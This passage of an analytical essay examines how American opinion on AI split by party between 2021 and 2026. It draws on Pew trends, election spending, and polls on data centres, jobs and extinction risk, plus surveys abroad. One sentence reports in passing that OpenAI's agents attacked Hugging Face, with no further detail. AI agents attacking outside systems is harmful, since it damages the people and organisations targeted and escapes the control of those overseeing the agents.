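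As the objection says, AI companies could afford to spend far more than Monsanto could. Nvidia was worth $5 trillion in late 2025, more than 100 times as much as Monsanto in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation. But the AI industry's election spending was nowhere near 100 times as large. Opponents of Proposition 37, California's 2012 measure on labelling GM food, spent about $46 million in that one state, not much less than Leading the Future spent on the midterms nationwide.

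AI companies may spend far more once Congress is close to passing a law that would cost them money. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and says it will continue in 2028.

Neither side of the 2023 argument allowed for a split in the industry. Organic food businesses had helped fund Proposition 37, much as Anthropic helped fund Public First, but the measure's supporters had only about a fifth as much money as their opponents. In 2026 the campaign for regulation could match the funding of the industry's main super PAC network, as long as Anthropic still thought regulation was worth paying for.

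## Whether American opinion on AI has divided by party

Both AI super PAC networks backed Democrats as well as Republicans, so voters could not easily associate fear of AI with one party during the 2026 campaign. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the share who were more concerned, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. The party gap is the Republican share minus the Democratic share, so a negative gap means Democrats were more worried.

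| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | 13 points |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | −1 point |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | −7 points |

Republicans were at first clearly more worried about AI than Democrats. The gap had closed by 2025, and in 2026 Democrats were the more worried party, a total swing of 21 points.

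Up to 2023, concern about AI rose by similar amounts in both parties, by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. Since then it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so it does not show this divergence.

Pew found that since 2023, concern about AI has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, with no significant change among moderates in either party. This looks more like a political change than a response to the technology itself, because people with strong political views tend to follow politics closely and pick up party cues first. Better chatbots or lay-offs would presumably have worried some moderates too.

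Republicans have become less worried about AI since 2023 without becoming keen on it. In 2026, only 10% were more excited than concerned, compared with 9% in 2023, while the share who felt both equally grew from 31% to 40%. Republicans were still slightly more concerned than in 2021. The 7-point gap between the parties is small compared with the gaps in other disputes. The gap on nuclear power has mostly been around 20 points, and the gap on whether global warming had begun was 34 points by 2008.

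### What both parties want

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults, including large majorities of both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most Democrats and Republicans also wanted the government to protect workers. The parties differed more on other priorities, with Republicans more concerned about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats more concerned about the environment.

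WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll that autumn would prefer a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI to one who wanted to press ahead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a CBS and YouGov poll in which most people wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted to stop it, and most also thought America must develop it faster than China. Many people evidently want both to slow AI down and to stay ahead of China, although campaigners on each side treat these views as opposites.

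Agreement on human control is easy to get, because hardly anyone will tell a pollster that AI should escape it. The AP-NORC poll also asked a less one-sided question, about the speed of development: 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, a gap of roughly 25 points. The worry was common in both parties, but they were at least roughly as far apart as they are on nuclear power.

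Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. In April 2026 voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

### The Times/Siena poll and the exit polls

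The New York Times and Siena University surveyed 1,503 likely voters from 8 to 13 September 2026, the same week as the AI executives' calls for a slowdown. Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) ("How popular is AI among voters?") reports that 42% trusted the Republicans more on AI and 40% the Democrats. The Democrats led on every other issue in the poll.

In the same poll, 61% of voters opposed building data centres for AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Fewer than 1% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that would decide their vote. The poll included no questions about AI safety, so it did not measure how people were reacting to warnings about extinction.

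After the November election, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. The two results don't conflict, because voters who are asked for their single most important issue usually name the economy but can still agree that data centres mattered.

CBS also found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good. News organisations published different percentages for this, but AP, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and Versant were sharing one survey of about 80,000 voters by the polling firm SSRS, as Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) explains. Their figures are therefore not independent evidence. The most likely reason the figures differ is that the outlets took them at different times. Pollsters adjust exit polls like this one to match the official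 count as it comes in, and CBS warned readers that its results would keep changing.

Exit polls also describe only people who voted. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to President Trump, so voters that year may have been more hostile to AI than the public as a whole. Even so, most Republicans in the survey opposed a data centre in their area, and voters were split over which party would handle AI better.

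### Which dangers divide the parties

In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several dangers separately, in a poll reported by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs. The table lists the other results with those from polls already described, starting with the smallest partisan gaps.

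| View, in 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 68% | 75% | −7 points | Pew Research Center |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 55% | 68% | −13 points | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction | 24% | 40% | −16 points | The Pulse of NH |
| AI is bad for society | 47% | 63% | −16 points | The Pulse of NH |
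| AI is developing too fast | about half | about three-quarters | roughly −25 points | Los Angeles Times |
| Opposed to building AI data centres | 47% | 75% | −28 points | Infobae |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 36% | 66% | −30 points | The Pulse of NH |
| Opposed to an AI data centre in one's own community | 55% | 85% | −30 points | WSHU |

Differences of a few points between rows mean little, because the samples and wording vary. But the widest gaps concern inequality and data centres, and the parties were divided over inequality and the environment before AI became an issue. The gap on extinction, the subject of the loudest warnings, is about half as wide. Democrats seem to have added AI to their existing complaints about business.

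However, Republicans and very conservative voters were among the most worried groups in a poll from late February and early March 2026. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Seven months later, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction.

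Republicans may have changed their minds in between. During those months OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI executives called for a slowdown, and Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. If so, this would be the best example of backlash in any of these polls, though Republicans would have been following Trump as much as reacting against campaigners. But the questions were different, and a person can be very worried that machines will end up in charge without expecting them to kill everybody. The CBS/YouGov poll, which began two days after Trump publicly rejected guardrails, found that views on AI did not closely follow party lines. Only answers to the same question from before and after September could show whether Republicans changed their minds.

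### Did warnings about extinction cause the split?

Pew conducted its 2022 survey in December, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and its next one in the summer of 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between the two surveys. Concern rose by almost the same amount in both parties, much as it did in the imaginary country where worry spread evenly. The campaign can't explain all of the rise, because millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time in the same months. But if the campaign's opening had provoked a partisan backlash, the gap between the parties should have moved by more than one point.

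The campaign's second big push began in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and continued with the statement on superintelligence. Between June 2025 and June 2026, concern fell by one point among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats. The second push might have helped to worry Democrats, but it came too late to explain most of the Republican decline, which happened before June 2025.

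The Fox result on machines taking control also suggests that extinction warnings did not originally cause the party divide, because Republicans had warmed to AI in general without first rejecting the warning. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* found that in November 2025 Republicans were already more positive than Democrats about AI's effect on jobs, daily life and society. Four months later they were still more worried than other voters about machines taking control, the danger closest to the campaigners' message.

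None of these polls isolates the effect of AI risk advocacy, because none compares people who encountered the campaign's warnings with similar people who did not, or follows the same people as the warnings reached them. Timing can make an explanation more or less plausible, but an effect that built up over several years would be very hard to see in six annual surveys.

### Trump and the party in power

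The largest change in a single year coincided with the change of president. Between the summer of 2024 and June 2025, Republican concern fell by five points and Democratic concern rose by five, half of the 20-point swing since 2023. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and several of the best-known technology executives attended his inauguration. This gave even Democrats who had never thought much about AI a political reason to distrust it.

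This explanation has two versions. Republicans might have been following Trump's support for the AI industry, or they might have felt calmer about most things with their own party in charge. Americans' views of the economy regularly shift this way when the presidency changes party. In January 2026 only 36% of voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, but 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were (Fox News, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026). That fits the second version, because these voters were not saying that AI needed no regulation.

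Both versions predict similar timing, so the Pew series is not enough to tell which is right. A future Democratic presidency would be a better test. If concern depends on which party holds the presidency, Republican concern should rise again after the handover, whatever the new president thinks of AI.

Neither version explains everything. Republican concern had fallen by four points by the summer of 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, though a change that small could be partly chance. Republicans have also not always followed Trump on practical questions. His administration told federal agencies to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, but 55% of Republicans in the Quinnipiac poll opposed having a data centre nearby. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

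Some of the swing may come from people changing party rather than changing their opinion of AI. Voters under 30 were roughly split between Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024, but about seven in ten voted for Democratic House candidates in 2026. Young adults are also among those most hostile to AI, and 65% of them called it bad for society in the October poll. If young people who disliked AI moved from the Republicans to the Democrats, Democrats would be more worried about it on average and Republicans less so. The effect is probably modest, because only about one in ten midterm voters was under 30.

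### Data centres

Public opposition to data centres grew quickly enough to be a plausible cause. According to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026), 65% of Americans in March 2026 opposed having a data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. By the autumn, Quinnipiac found that nearly three-quarters of voters were opposed.

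A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June found that only 57% opposed having a data centre near them and 14% were happy to have one, which leaves 29% who took neither side (Reuters, 2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, only about 6% of Republicans took neither side. Part of the difference between the polls is probably due to how easily people could avoid giving an opinion.

The dispute could have made Democrats warier of AI as a whole, because it links AI to climate change. In September 2025 about half of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's environmental effects, compared with a third of Republicans (Newsmax's *AP-NORC Poll* (2025)). Public concern about these effects grew over the following year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Among opponents of data centres in the Times/Siena poll, Democrats mentioned the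 environment almost twice as often as Republicans. Republicans were more likely to say they just distrusted AI.

Electricity bills divide the parties much less. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties. An argument about bills should therefore raise concern in both parties without changing the gap between them.

Data centres don't explain why Republicans became less worried about AI. Republicans often dislike data centres too, so years of local disputes should have raised their concern. The timing also fits poorly, because the party gap had already closed by June 2025, before most of the disputes had made national news. At most, data centres may account for some of the later rise in concern among Democrats.

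Dislike of AI may even cause opposition to data centres, rather than the other way round. CBS found that opposition to a local data centre came from voters who expected AI to do more harm than good, and that those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Someone who already dislikes AI will probably dislike a data centre whether or not it uses much water.

The industry lost nearly all the local ballot measures of November 2026, but these results are weaker evidence of national opinion than they seem. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The institute generally opposes regulation and so has an interest in playing the results down, but the point is fair. Opponents of data centres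 often want something short of a ban. In the Times/Siena poll, 56% of them preferred limits on construction, and TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) puts support for a total ban at 38%.

### Jobs

Worry about jobs fits the change among Democrats better than worry about data centres does. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026, the figures were 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats. Democrats went from 12 points below Republicans to 7 points above them, mostly because the share of Democrats expecting fewer jobs rose by 17 points.

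People who expect AI to take jobs also tend to be more pessimistic about it in other ways. The CBS/YouGov poll found that this expectation was one of the main differences between optimists and pessimists. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points in the year to March 2026, to 70%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, to 55%. These figures don't show which worry came first.

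It is less clear why the news about jobs affected Democrats so much more than Republicans. Republicans may have shifted less because most of them already expected job losses in 2024. Or Democrats may have come to dislike an industry allied with Trump and so become more willing to believe bad news about its effects.

Job fears can't explain the fall in Republicans' general concern about AI, because their expectations about jobs barely changed. They now seem more at ease with AI, though they still expect it to put people out of work. This is what one would expect if politics had caused much of the fall in concern.

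### Left and right in other countries

If the left naturally wanted AI regulated and the right did not, the same division should appear abroad. To look for it, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people online in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, and measured ideology by averaging the answers to three questions about income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibilities.

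People on the left and right supported regulation about equally. In an experiment in the same study, participants chose between pairs of proposed rules. Each rule aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favour government rules more than people on the right would, but ideology made no clear difference here either and mattered less than how risky people thought AI was.

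This is good evidence against a universal left–right divide, but it has limits. The main ideology results pool all seven countries, so opposite patterns in two of them could cancel out. The survey measured economic views, which are not the same as party loyalty. A Republican voter, for example, may have strong views on immigration but not on private ownership. The survey also took place about midway between the Pew surveys that found party gaps of −1 and −7 points, so there was little division in the US to detect.

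A German study does find a link with politics. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a government telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, which asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. The study grouped respondents as left, right or other by how they intended to vote, and used a statistical model to find which answers helped to predict others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment, and on whether people thought the EU's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or too lenient.

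The two results can both be right, since a German's voting intention may predict her view of AI rules even if her opinion on income equality does not. She may also be judging the government or the EU as much as the technology. The German model can't show that politics shaped people's views of AI, because the researchers allowed voting intention to influence opinions about AI but not the reverse.

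The American figures give reason to doubt that either party has a fixed position on AI. Democrats and Republicans now differ over AI much as egalitarians and individualists differed over nanotechnology in Dan Kahan's experiment. But in 2021 Republicans were more worried than Democrats, by 14 points, and their general attitude to business and regulation has hardly reversed since then.
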